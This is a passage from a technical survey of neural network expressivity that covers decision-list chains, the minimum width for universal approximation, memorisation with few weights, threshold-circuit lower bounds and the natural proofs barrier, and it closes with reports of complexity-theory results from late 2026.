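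Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own example, the majority of XORs, looks simpler. It is 1 if $x$ and $y$ differ in more than half of their $n$ positions. Its table has fairly large monochromatic rectangles. For instance, two strings with at most $n/4$ ones each differ in at most $n/2$ positions, so the value is 0 for every such pair. Harper's theorem on distances between sets of bit strings implies that no monochromatic square, with equally many rows and columns, is much larger than this one. Strings with so few ones make up about $2^{-0.18n}$ of all strings, so every linear decision list for the function needs at least $2^{0.18n}$ rules once $n$ is large enough.

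### Wide networks for the same functions

Both functions are easy for networks with several units in a layer. For the majority of XORs, two threshold units compute $[x_i + y_i \ge 1]$ and $[x_i + y_i \ge 2]$ for each position $i$. Their difference is the XOR of $x_i$ and $y_i$, so an output unit can add up the differences and check whether the total exceeds $n/2$. For the inner product, $n$ units compute $[x_i + y_i \ge 2]$, which is 1 when both bits are 1. A second layer of $n$ units and an output unit then compute the parity of these results with alternating weights, as in the parity network described earlier. Each network has $2n+1$ units. The table compares them with chains for $n = 100$, which means 200 input bits:

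| Function | Units in a width-one chain | Units in the wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of XORs | at least 1.7 million | 201, in two layers |
| Inner product modulo 2 | at least 560 trillion | 201, in three layers |

Turán and Vatan asked whether small two-layer networks of majority units can compute anything that short lists cannot. A majority unit gives all its inputs equal weight and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. The answer is yes, because short lists cannot compute the majority of XORs, but a two-layer network of majority units can, with a number of units proportional to $n$.

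Short chains can also compute some functions that small two-layer networks cannot. One such function takes several groups of bits, finds the last group in which all bits are 1, and outputs 1 if that group's position is odd. A chain can check the groups from last to first with one rule each. Chattopadhyay and colleagues combine earlier results to show that, for suitable groups, no two-layer network of majority units with polynomial size computes this function.

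With large enough weights, two layers can compute any linear decision list. A separate unit evaluates each test, and the output unit weights earlier rules heavily enough that later ones cannot outweigh them. For the three-bit parity list, if $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the results of the three tests in order, the output unit is $[4L_1 - 2L_2 + L_3 \ge 1]$. The weights double with each additional rule. A chain avoids this growth because its latch weight only has to exceed the largest sum in a single test. As of 2019, it was still an open question whether large weights inside the tests can make lists substantially shorter.

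### Building a chain from data

The sorted cuts fit any sample but don't use patterns that could make the chain shorter. Two older methods look for such patterns by adding one unit at a time, working from opposite ends of the chain.

Gallant trains each unit in his tower with his "pocket algorithm", which builds on the perceptron rule. That rule adds an example's inputs to the weights when the unit wrongly outputs 0 and subtracts them when it wrongly outputs 1. If no single cut separates the examples, the weights never settle, so the pocket algorithm keeps a copy of the best ones found so far. The probability that this copy is optimal approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In a first comparison with another standard method, the pocket algorithm reduced misclassifications by roughly 20 per cent.

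Gallant guarantees that, with any chosen probability below 1, the tower ends up labelling as many training examples correctly as possible. Training may still be slow, because finding the best single cut for inseparable examples is NP-hard. The guarantee also relies on inputs, such as bit strings, where one cut can isolate any example.

With real-valued inputs, the tower can get stuck. In the example of five points on a line, the first unit might be $[x \ge 4.5]$, which gets three points right, the most any single cut can. The best second unit can then output 1 on points 1 and 5 and 0 on the others, so that only point 3 is wrong. No third unit can correct this error. It would have to output 1 on point 3 and 0 on points 2 and 4, but the previous bit is 0 on all three. Separating them would therefore require a fixed output of 0 on both sides of point 3, and a unit's two fixed areas always have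 opposite outputs. The three-unit solution above begins with $[x \ge 2.5]$, which also gets three points right, so the training score can't be used to choose the better start.

Marchand, Golea and Ruján's method, which Reed and Marks describe, starts with the first rule of the list, which is the last unit of the chain. It looks for a cut that has points of only one class on one side, removes those points, and repeats the search until only one class is left. Marchand and Golea later called the resulting classifiers "neural decision lists". The original version puts all the units in one hidden layer and combines them with exponentially growing weights, as in the two-layer form above.

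This method cannot get stuck in the same way, because each rule only has to correctly classify the points it removes. A rule can always cut off a corner of the hull of the remaining points, so each step removes at least one point. Gordon (1996), in *A convergence theorem for incremental learning with real-valued inputs*, proved that methods that add hidden units incrementally in this way need at most $N-1$ of them.

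To keep the list short, each cut should remove as many points as possible. On three-bit parity, the first cut can remove only one string, such as 000. With 000 gone, the second cut can remove the three strings with a single 1, and a third separates 111 from the strings with two 1s. The resulting list has four rules, as many as the list at the start of this section.

Finding the largest removable group is NP-hard in general, so the method uses a greedy search. It starts with a cut that isolates one point, then tries to add other points of the same class one by one, using the perceptron rule to adjust the weights. It keeps a change only if the cut still excludes the other class. After repeating this from different starting points and for both classes, it chooses the cut that removes the largest share of its class. Reed and Marks point out that this doesn't always find the best cut. For $N$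 points, the search needs on the order of $N^2$ runs of the perceptron rule, or about a million for 1,000 points. They still consider its running time reasonable compared with back-propagation (the standard way of computing gradients for training) on many problems.

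## How narrow or small a network can be, and the precision this requires

The chains in the last two sections need only one unit per layer because they have skip connections. Without skip connections, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer loses, so a network needs a minimum width to be universal, however deep it is.

How narrow or small a network can be depends on the number of inputs $n$, the number of outputs $m$, the activation function and the measure of error. The uniform norm is the largest error at any input. An $L^p$ norm averages the $p$th power of the error over all inputs, so a network can have a small $L^p$ error and be badly wrong on a small set of inputs.

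### Why a narrow ReLU network cannot enclose a region

A first layer with fewer than $n$ units computes fewer than $n$ weighted sums, so the input can move in some direction without changing any of them. The network then cannot approximate a function that varies in every direction, such as the squared distance from a point.

A network with exactly $n$ units in every layer can pass on the whole input but cannot enclose a bounded region. Hanin and Sellke (2017) used this in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* to prove that ReLU networks of width $n$ are not universal. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that every connected piece of such a classifier's decision regions is unbounded.

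The argument follows a path outwards from any input $x$. We can assume that the weighted sums in each layer determine that layer's inputs, because a tiny change to the weights makes this true. There are two cases:

- **Some unit's sum is zero or negative at $x$.** Take the first layer with such a unit. Lowering the unit's sum further changes nothing, because its output stays at 0. All the units in earlier layers are active, so up to this point the network is linear apart from added constants, and ever lower sums correspond to inputs along a straight ray from $x$. The network's output is constant along this ray until a unit in an earlier layer reaches zero. If that happens, the same argument applies from there with the earlier layer. There are finitely many layers, so the path eventually runs to infinity.
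- **Every unit's sum is positive at $x$.** Near $x$ the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so there is a direction in which it does not fall. Moving that way either continues forever or reaches a point where some unit's sum is zero, and the first case takes over.

So from every input, there is a path to infinity along which the output never decreases. If the network labels an input 1 when the output exceeds a threshold, every connected piece of the region labelled 1 is unbounded. A network of width two therefore cannot separate a disc from a ring around it.

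Lin and Jegelka trained networks to separate a disc of radius 1 from a surrounding ring between radius 2 and 3. The width-two networks learned a boundary that had roughly the same shape at every depth and never closed. A residual network with one unit per hidden layer closed the boundary once it had at least two hidden layers. Each of these layers replaces $x$ with $x + v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + c)$, where $u$ and $v$ are weight vectors. When the unit is inactive, $x$ passes to the next layer unchanged, so different inputs do not collapse into one.

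Two such layers can enclose a diamond. The first replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, which equals $|x_1|$, and the second does the same to $x_2$. The output $1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$ is positive only inside the diamond whose corners are one unit from the origin along each axis.

To approximate any integrable function in the $L^1$ norm, Lin and Jegelka divide the input space into a grid and first build a function with a different value on each cell. They then correct these values one at a time, from highest to lowest, because a single ReLU can change everything above a given level while leaving the rest unchanged. The number of layers is proportional to the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the input dimension $n$. They acknowledge that one could count the copy of the input carried from layer to layer as $n$ further units, giving a width of $n+1$. Each layer would still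 have only on the order of $n$ connections, compared with $n^2$ in a fully connected network.

### The minimum width for universal approximation

One unit more than the number of inputs is enough for a ReLU network with one output. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, $n$ units carry the input from layer to layer and the remaining unit holds a running value $y$. Each layer compares $y$ with a new weighted sum $\ell(x)$ and keeps the larger or the smaller. For the larger, it uses

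$$\max(y, \ell(x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - \ell(x)) + \ell(x).$$

A long enough sequence of these steps approximates any continuous function on a bounded region. With $m$ outputs, the network holds $m$ running values, so width $n+m$ is enough. The minimum width for approximation in the uniform norm is therefore between $n+1$ and $n+m$, which makes it exactly $n+1$ for a single output.

This construction can be extremely deep. If the function changes by at most $\varepsilon$ over a distance $r$, and the region has diameter $D$, the depth is on the order of $(D/r)^{n+1}$, with a constant factor inside the brackets. For $n = 20$ inputs and $D/r = 10$, this is $10^{21}$ layers even without the constant.

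Kidger and Lyons extended the idea to almost any activation function $\rho$, with width $n+m+2$ in the uniform norm. They require $\rho$ to be continuous, not a straight line, and to have a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point. This includes nonlinear polynomials, which are not universal with a single hidden layer. If $\rho$ is not a polynomial, width $n+m+1$ is enough.

The network's units store values using a tiny, almost straight piece of the activation function $\rho$. For example, let $\rho(z) = z^2$. To store $x = 1$, the network feeds the unit $1 + 0.001x$, gets 1.002001, subtracts 1 and divides by 0.002. The result is 1.0005. A smaller multiplier gives a more accurate result, but the unit's output then needs more digits.

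The minimum width is smaller for average error than for worst-case error. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu and colleagues, 2017) proves that ReLU networks of width $n+4$ can approximate every integrable function of $n$ inputs in the $L^1$ norm. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exact minimum for $L^p$ functions on the whole space is the larger of $n+1$ and $m$, where $m$ is the number of outputs. On a bounded region, the minimum falls to the largest of $n$, $m$ and 2, as shown in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023). *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) proves the same minimum for sigmoid and tanh units.

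The uniform norm requires more width, for topological reasons. Hwang proved in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* (2023) that maps from the plane to the plane need width 4. His example wraps a ring around the origin twice, so that opposite points of the unit circle have the same image. An arbitrarily small change turns a network of width 3 into a one-to-one map into three-dimensional space followed by a linear map to the two outputs. If this network approximated the example, it would send some loop of inputs exactly onto the unit circle, going around twice. The loop's image in three-dimensional space would then lie on a cylinder and wind around it twice before closing. Such a curve must cross itself, which is impossible because a one-to-one map cannot send two inputs to the same point.

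*The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space* (Chu and Weinkove, 2026) extends this argument to higher dimensions and proves that the minimum width for ReLU networks is exactly $n+m$ when $n$ is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and $m$ is at most $n$. The minimum is still unknown for most other combinations, but it is not always $n+m$. For ELU and SELU, two variants of the ReLU, *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves that a width equal to the larger of $2n+1$ and $m$ is enough. With 2 inputs and 10 outputs, this width is 10, while $n+m$ is 12.

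| Error | Inputs | Activation | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L^p$ | whole space | ReLU | $\max(n+1, m)$ | Park and colleagues |
| $L^p$ | bounded region | ReLU | $\max(n, m, 2)$ | Kim and colleagues |
| Uniform | bounded region | ReLU, one output | $n+1$ | Hanin and Sellke |
| Uniform | bounded region | ReLU, $n$ = 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and $m \le n$ | $n+m$ | Chu and Weinkove |
| Uniform | bounded region | ReLU and threshold units | $\max(n+1, m)$ | Park and colleagues |
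| Uniform | bounded region | almost any | at most $n+m+2$ | Kidger and Lyons |

Lu and colleagues also asked how much larger a narrow network must be to replace a wide one. They showed that much narrower networks cannot approximate some wide three-layer networks without a polynomial increase in depth, and left open whether the increase could be exponential. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that an exponential increase is not needed, because a narrow network can approximate any network of depth $L$ with about $L$ times as many parameters. The narrow network's width depends only on the number of inputs.

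### Packing the input into one number

With $n$ units to carry the input and $m$ to hold the outputs, a network needs width $n+m$. Park and colleagues get below this by compressing the whole input into a single number, so that the network no longer has to carry the input while it builds the outputs. Their construction has three parts:

- The encoder rounds each input down to $K$ binary digits and writes the results one after another as a single number, the codeword.
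- The memoriser maps each codeword to a second codeword, which contains all the outputs to $M$ digits each.
- The decoder separates the second codeword into the $m$ outputs.

For example, suppose the target function has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its outputs are their average and the distance between them. With three digits for each number, the input (0.7, 0.4) goes through these steps:

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
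|---|---|---|
| Rounded inputs | 0.101 and 0.011 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| Codeword | 0.101011 | 0.671875 |
| Codeword for the outputs | 0.100010 | 0.53125 |
| Outputs | 0.100 and 0.010 | 0.5 and 0.25 |

The correct outputs are 0.55 and 0.3. More digits would bring the result as close to them as we like.

The encoder needs $n+1$ units per layer, because it rounds one input at a time while holding the others unchanged. The memoriser works with a single number and needs only two units per layer. The decoder needs $m$, because it can get the last output by subtracting the others from the codeword. In the example, it extracts 0.5, subtracts it from 0.53125 and multiplies the remainder by 8 to get 0.25. The three parts run one after another, so the network's width is the larger of $n+1$ and $m$.

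Rounding also explains why it matters whether we measure the average error or the largest error. The rounded value jumps as the input increases, and a threshold unit can reproduce these jumps exactly. A ReLU network can only replace each jump with a steep ramp, and inputs on the ramp get meaningless codewords. We can make the ramps narrow enough to keep the average error small, but the largest error stays large.

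A network this narrow needs high precision. A codeword has $nK$ binary digits, so an image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each needs 6,272. The standard 64-bit number format has 53 significant binary digits, enough for only six pixels. Small errors in a codeword can also cause large errors in the output. In the example, the neighbouring codewords 0.101111 and 0.110000 represent the inputs (0.625, 0.875) and (0.75, 0). The memoriser's output falls from 0.78125 to 0.46875 between them, so it magnifies any error there 20 times.

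The memoriser also needs an entry for each of the $2^{nK}$ codewords, and its depth grows with the number of entries. The example has only 64 codewords, but with 20 inputs there would be $2^{60}$, about a billion billion.

### A fixed number of units for every function

With a specially designed activation function, even the total number of units can stay fixed. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved in 1999 that, for some smooth, increasing activation function, a network with two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function of $n$ inputs on a bounded region to any accuracy, using a number of units that depends only on $n$.

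The idea is easier to see with one input and an activation function that doesn't have to increase. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be arranged in an infinite list, and every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is as close as we like to some polynomial on the list. Let the activation function $\sigma$ follow the first polynomial between 2 and 3, the second between 4 and 5, and so on, with smooth connections in between. Then $\sigma(x + 2k)$ is the $k$th polynomial for $x$ between 0 and 1, so a single unit can approximate any continuous function on that interval. For several inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus use Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that any continuous function of $n$ variables can be written using only sums and functions of one variable.

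The number $k$ contains all the information about the target. With two labels, 1,000 points can be labelled in $2^{1000}$ ways, so a unit that can produce every labelling by changing only $k$ needs values of $k$ about 1,000 binary digits long.

### Memorising data with few weights

Ordinary ReLU networks can also store a lot of information in a few weights with many bits each, but only up to a limit. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that one hidden layer of about $N/n$ threshold units can produce any labelling of $N$ points in $n$ dimensions, provided no hyperplane contains more than $n$ of them. Each unit has about $n$ weights, so the network has about $N$ in total. In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) found that Baum's construction and similar ones use much larger weights than necessary.

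Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters to about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network has width 12 and depth about $\sqrt{N}$, and each weight has up to about $\sqrt{N}$ digits. The points must be at least some minimum distance apart, and $n$ can be at most about $\sqrt{N}$.

The network first projects the points onto a line so that they are at least 2 apart, then divides them into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups of neighbours. For each group it stores two long integers, one with the positions of its points and one with their labels. Suppose a group has points at 12, 15 and 20 with labels 1, 0 and 1. In five binary digits, the positions are 01100, 01111 and 10100, which are joined to make 011000111110100, or 12,788. The labels are joined to make 101, or 5.

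Given an input at position 15, the network finds the input's group and retrieves the group's two stored numbers, 12,788 and 5. It then reads the first number five binary digits at a time and compares each block with the input. The second block matches, so the network outputs the second label, 0. All the groups share the layers that read the digits, so about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to store the numbers and read them.

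A network with few weights needs many bits per weight to be able to fit every labeling of a large set of points. A network with fixed connections and $W$ weights of $B$ bits each has at most $2^{WB}$ different settings. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points with two labels, so $WB$ must be at least $N$. For a million points, a network with 32-bit weights therefore needs at least 31,250 of them, and a network with about 1,000 weights needs about 1,000 bits for each. Vardi and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for networks whose connections can also vary.

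Using more bits per weight cannot reduce the number of parameters much below $\sqrt{N}$. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that, in a class of networks that includes ReLU networks, a network with $W$ parameters can produce every labelling of a set of points only if the set has at most about $W^2$ points, no matter how precise the weights are. This limit does not apply to Maiorov and Pinkus's network because its activation function already contains an infinite list of functions.

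### How large the weights of a threshold unit must be

A single threshold unit can also need weights that take many bits to write down. When its inputs are bits, we can always replace its weights with integers without changing what it computes, but these integers may have to be very large.

A unit can compare two $k$-bit numbers, outputting 1 if the first is at least as large as the second, by weighting each bit of the first number by its usual value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and each bit of the second by the negative of that value. Integer weights cannot be much smaller. Let $a_i$ be the weight on bit $i$ of the first number, counting from 0. The unit outputs 1 when both numbers are $2^i$, but 0 when the first drops to $2^i - 1$. This change turns bit $i$ off and all the lower bits on, so $a_i$ must be greater than the sum of all the lower weights. The weights are therefore at least 1, 2, 4 and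 so on, and comparing two 50-bit numbers requires a weight of at least $2^{49}$.

*Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) traces the general upper bound on the size of integer weights, $2^{O(n \log n)}$ for $n$ input bits, to work by Saburo Muroga and colleagues in 1961. The proof scales the weights so that the sum is at least 1 above or below the threshold on every input. Some choice of weights then meets $n+1$ of these conditions with equality and is the only solution to the resulting equations. The equations' coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, so each weight is a ratio of two determinants with such entries, and all the weights have the same denominator. Multiplying by it gives integers of magnitude at most $(n+1)^{(n+1)/2}$, or about $2^{336}$ for 100 inputs.

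In 1994 Johan Håstad constructed a threshold function that needs weights of $2^{\Omega(n \log n)}$, so the upper bound is tight up to the constant in the exponent. Extra units can replace these large weights, since Mikael Goldmann, Håstad and Alexander Razborov proved in 1992 that a two-layer network of polynomial size with small integer weights can compute any threshold function.

### What survives in floating-point arithmetic

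Computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a limited range of exponents. The 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

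Packing soon fails under these conditions. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a network that reduces its input to one such number can distinguish at most 65,536 groups of inputs, however deep it is.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* that ReLU networks and threshold networks can still memorise data and approximate continuous functions in floating-point arithmetic. When only the significant digits are limited and the exponent can be any integer, the paper's constructions need as many parameters as the classical ones in exact arithmetic.

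Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, went further by allowing any order of addition and small errors in the activation function. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions can still exactly represent every function between given sets of floating-point numbers. This is possible because the number of inputs is finite, but even two 16-bit inputs have about four billion combinations.

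For any two different inputs, the activation function must allow some choice of weights that makes a first-layer unit give different outputs. Otherwise, later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs. The cosine function fails this requirement in several number formats, even when the computer rounds every value correctly.

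## Why most classifiers need huge circuits and no explicit example is proved

There are far more classifiers on $n$ bits than there are small networks, so most classifiers need a large one. Claude Shannon used this argument for electrical switching circuits in 1949, and it also works for threshold units. It doesn't identify any specific classifier that needs a large network.

### Counting classifiers and circuits

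A classifier on $n$ bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the $2^n$ strings, so there are $2^{2^n}$ classifiers. On two bits there are 16, and a single threshold unit can compute any of them except XOR and its complement. The share a single unit can compute falls quickly as $n$ grows, to 94,572 of about 4.3 billion on five bits.

To count the functions larger networks can compute, we start with one unit and $N$ points with $m$ coordinates each. We can shift and tilt the unit's hyperplane until it touches $m$ of the points, without any other point changing sides. These $m$ points determine the hyperplane, and there are fewer than $N^m$ ways to choose them. The unit can therefore divide the points in roughly $N^m$ ways at most, however precise its weights are.

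A threshold circuit is a network of threshold units whose inputs are bits. Suppose it has $s$ units and each unit can read the whole input and the outputs of all earlier units. Once we have fixed the earlier units, each of the $2^n$ strings gives the next unit a point with at most $n+s$ coordinates. The next unit can then divide the strings in about $(2^n)^{n+s} = 2^{n(n+s)}$ ways, so circuits with $s$ units compute at most about $2^{ns(n+s)}$ functions. Covering all $2^{2^n}$ classifiers requires

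$$ns(n+s) \ge 2^n, \quad \text{or about} \quad s \ge \sqrt{2^n/n}.$$

For 100 bits, this is about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ units. Somewhat smaller circuits compute almost none of the classifiers. With 70 trillion units, the exponent $ns(n+s)$ is $4.9 \times 10^{29}$, while $2^{100}$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$, so these circuits compute fewer than one in $2^{7 \times 10^{29}}$ of the classifiers. Oleg Lupanov proved in the early 1970s that on the order of $\sqrt{2^n/n}$ units are also enough to compute every function.

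The square root appears because $s$ units can have about $s^2/2$ connections between them, and each weight can contribute up to about $n$ bits to specifying the classifier. A circuit with $10^{14}$ units has on the order of $10^{28}$ connections, so it isn't a compact description of the classifier.

In a width-one chain, each unit reads only the $n$ input bits and one earlier output. It can divide the strings in about $2^{n(n+1)}$ ways, so chains of $s$ units compute at most about $2^{n(n+1)s}$ functions. Most classifiers therefore need chains of about $2^n/n^2$ units, which is $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ for 100 bits, a trillion times the bound for general circuits. The sorted cuts described earlier give a chain of $2^{n-1}$ units for any function, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100 bits, so for most functions of 100 bits the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 5,000.

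A typical classifier in this count is a table of random outputs, which nobody would want to compute. The useful classifiers may all be exceptions, so determining whether a particular one needs a huge circuit requires a different kind of proof.

### What is proved for particular functions

We could define a hard function as the first one, in some fixed order of truth tables, that no circuit with fewer than $10^{14}$ units computes. This definition is precise but of little use, because the obvious way to evaluate the function is to search through all circuits below that size. Researchers therefore look for an explicit function, which usually means one with a polynomial-time algorithm, or at least one in NP.

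In 1987, András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues proved the first exponential lower bound for two-layer threshold circuits, using an explicit function, the inner product modulo 2. The bound applies to circuits with small integer weights. Suppose the output unit gives each of its $s$ hidden units a weight of 1 or −1. Its sum must be at least 1 higher on every input with value 1 than on any input with value 0, so the average sums for the two classes also differ by at least 1. Some hidden unit must contribute at least $1/s$ of this difference, so it fires noticeably more often on one class than on the other and is a slightly useful classifier on its own.

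A hidden unit with small weights is almost useless for computing the inner product, because it fires at nearly the same rate on both classes. In the table of the inner product's values, any two different rows agree in exactly half of the columns. A standard inequality then shows that the numbers of 0s and 1s in any rectangle differ by at most $2^{3n/2}$, out of $2^{2n}$ cells in the table. If a unit gives every input bit a weight of 0, 1 or −1, the contribution of $x$ to its sum takes at most $n+1$ values. For each value, the rows that give it and the columns that then bring the sum up to the threshold form a rectangle. The unit therefore fires on at most $n+1$ rectangles, and its firing rates on the two classes differ by at most about $2(n+1)/2^{n/2}$.

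So $s$ must be at least about $2^{n/2}/(2n+2)$. For $n = 100$, this is more than 5 trillion hidden units, compared with 201 units for the three-layer network described earlier.

Exponential lower bounds also exist for circuits in which only the output unit can have large weights. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives a function $F$ that such a circuit computes with polynomially many units, but the AND of two copies of $F$ on separate inputs needs $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ units.

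When both layers can have arbitrary weights, the proved bounds are only small powers of $n$. In 2016, Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the first bound that grows faster than $n$, using a function that Alexander Andreev had designed to make the counting argument explicit. Half of the input to Andreev's function is the full truth table of a function $g$ on $k$ bits, where $k$ is about $\log_2 n$. The other half is $k$ groups of bits, whose parities form a $k$-bit string. The output is the value of $g$ on that string.

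A counting argument shows that some functions $g$ need about $2^k/k^2 \approx n/\log^2 n$ hidden units in a two-layer circuit. We put the table of such a $g$ in the first half of the input. In the second half, we leave one randomly chosen bit in each group free and set the others to random values. The free bits can still produce every combination of parities, so the remaining circuit has to compute $g$.

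But most of the hidden units have become constant. If a unit has equal weights, for example, the sum of its fixed inputs varies over a range of about $\sqrt{n}$, so it is rarely close enough to the threshold for the few free bits to change the unit's output. Kane and Williams showed that a unit with any weights stays non-constant with probability at most about $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. For $n/\log^2 n$ units to stay non-constant, the circuit must have started with at least about $n^{1.5}/\log^3 n$ units.

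*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reviews what researchers have proved for threshold circuits. The main bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors, are:

| Circuit | Explicit function | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, small weights | Inner product modulo 2 | exponentially many units |
| Two layers, any weights | Andreev's function | $n^{1.5}$ units |
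| Three layers, small weights | A function in P | $n^{1.5}$ units |
| $d$ layers, any weights | Parity | $n^{1+\alpha_d}$ connections, with $\alpha_d > 0$ |
| Any depth, any weights | Inner product modulo 2 | order of $n$ units |

Some of these bounds depend on the hard threshold. When the smooth sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ replaces it, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* constructs three-layer networks for parity with only $O(n)$ connections. For the inner product, it constructs sigmoid networks with $O(\sqrt{n \log n})$ units, but their depth grows with $n$ and they need unrestricted weights.

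### TC0 and the natural proofs barrier

TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Such circuits can multiply long lists of numbers. Nobody has proved that any particular function in NP lies outside TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) calls superpolynomial lower bounds for this class a central open problem. Even some two-layer cases have been open for decades. One of them, according to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025), is a weighted sum of units that each test whether a linear combination of their inputs exactly equals a given value.

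The same gap exists for ReLU networks that output a label. If the weights are integers, a threshold unit's sum minus its threshold is an integer $z$, and its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Krishnan and Mossel use this to turn any threshold circuit into a ReLU network of twice the depth. An explicit classifier that no ReLU network of constant depth and polynomial size computes would therefore also lie outside TC0. (They do prove unconditional bounds for networks that output exact real numbers.)

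Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation for the lack of progress in 1997. They observed that most known lower bounds for circuits rely on a property of truth tables that meets three conditions:

- A noticeable fraction of all functions have the property.
- No function with small circuits of the relevant kind has it.
- An algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the truth table, which is $2^n$.

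Razborov and Rudich called such a proof "natural". The proof of the lower bound for the inner product is an example. It uses the property that 0s and 1s are nearly balanced in every large rectangle of the table. Almost every table has this property, and a standard matrix calculation can confirm it quickly.

A natural proof against TC0 would break some forms of cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, one for each secret key, that nobody can feasibly distinguish from random functions without the key. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed such a family inside TC0, with security based on the difficulty of problems in number theory. An attacker could test an unknown function's truth table for the property used in the proof. A random function would often pass, but a member of the family never would, since it has small circuits. The test would take time polynomial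 in $2^n$, but if the attacker chose a version of the family with keys much longer than $n$, this would still be far less time than breaking the family should take.

If the Naor-Reingold family is secure, any proof that a function lies outside TC0 must violate one of the three conditions. The counting argument violates the last one, because nobody has a fast test for whether a truth table needs large circuits. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) notes that threshold circuits with four layers can already compute candidate pseudorandom functions, so the barrier applies from four layers up. The barrier doesn't explain why lower bounds are so difficult to prove for two layers with arbitrary weights, where an exponential separation from three layers is still open.

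### New lower bounds in late 2026

Several lower bounds that had been open for decades were proved in the autumn of 2026, though none of them applies to TC0. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP and VNP are the counterparts of P and NP for algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials by addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs, needs size $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, and OpenAI's gives $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the size of the best known circuits, which is about $2^n$.

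This doesn't settle anything for classifiers, because an algebraic circuit has to produce the polynomial as a formal expression, whereas a circuit on bits only has to give the right answer when every input is 0 or 1. Zhou (2026) stresses this difference in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*.

For a long time, the best lower bounds on the number of two-input gates needed to compute an explicit function were small multiples of $n$. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the record as $3.1n$ and notes that a recent preprint reports $3.5n$. A random function, by contrast, needs exponentially many gates. Zhou credits Weis with the first bound for a function in P that grows faster than linearly, $N(\log N)^\eta$ for inputs of $N$ bits and some constant $\eta > 0$. Zhou extends this result to the very simple problem of deciding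 whether any two statements in a list contradict each other, where each statement declares one named variable true or false.

These bounds count two-input gates. A circuit of fewer than $5n$ such gates can check whether more than half of $n$ bits are 1, which a single threshold unit can also do. A bound only slightly above linear therefore implies almost nothing about how many threshold units a function needs.

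Aaronson went further in his next post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), and wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Even such a proof would not automatically give a lower bound for TC0, because a family of circuits can use a different design for each input length, while a problem in P is solved by a single algorithm for all lengths.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

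Because so few unconditional lower bounds are known, researchers have mostly worked with conditional ones, which assume that one problem is hard and deduce that others are too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables $n$, was a standard assumption. OpenAI posted a preprint refuting it on 17 October 2026 and announced the result on 26 October. Anthropic's model independently found a refutation, as Samoilova (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*.

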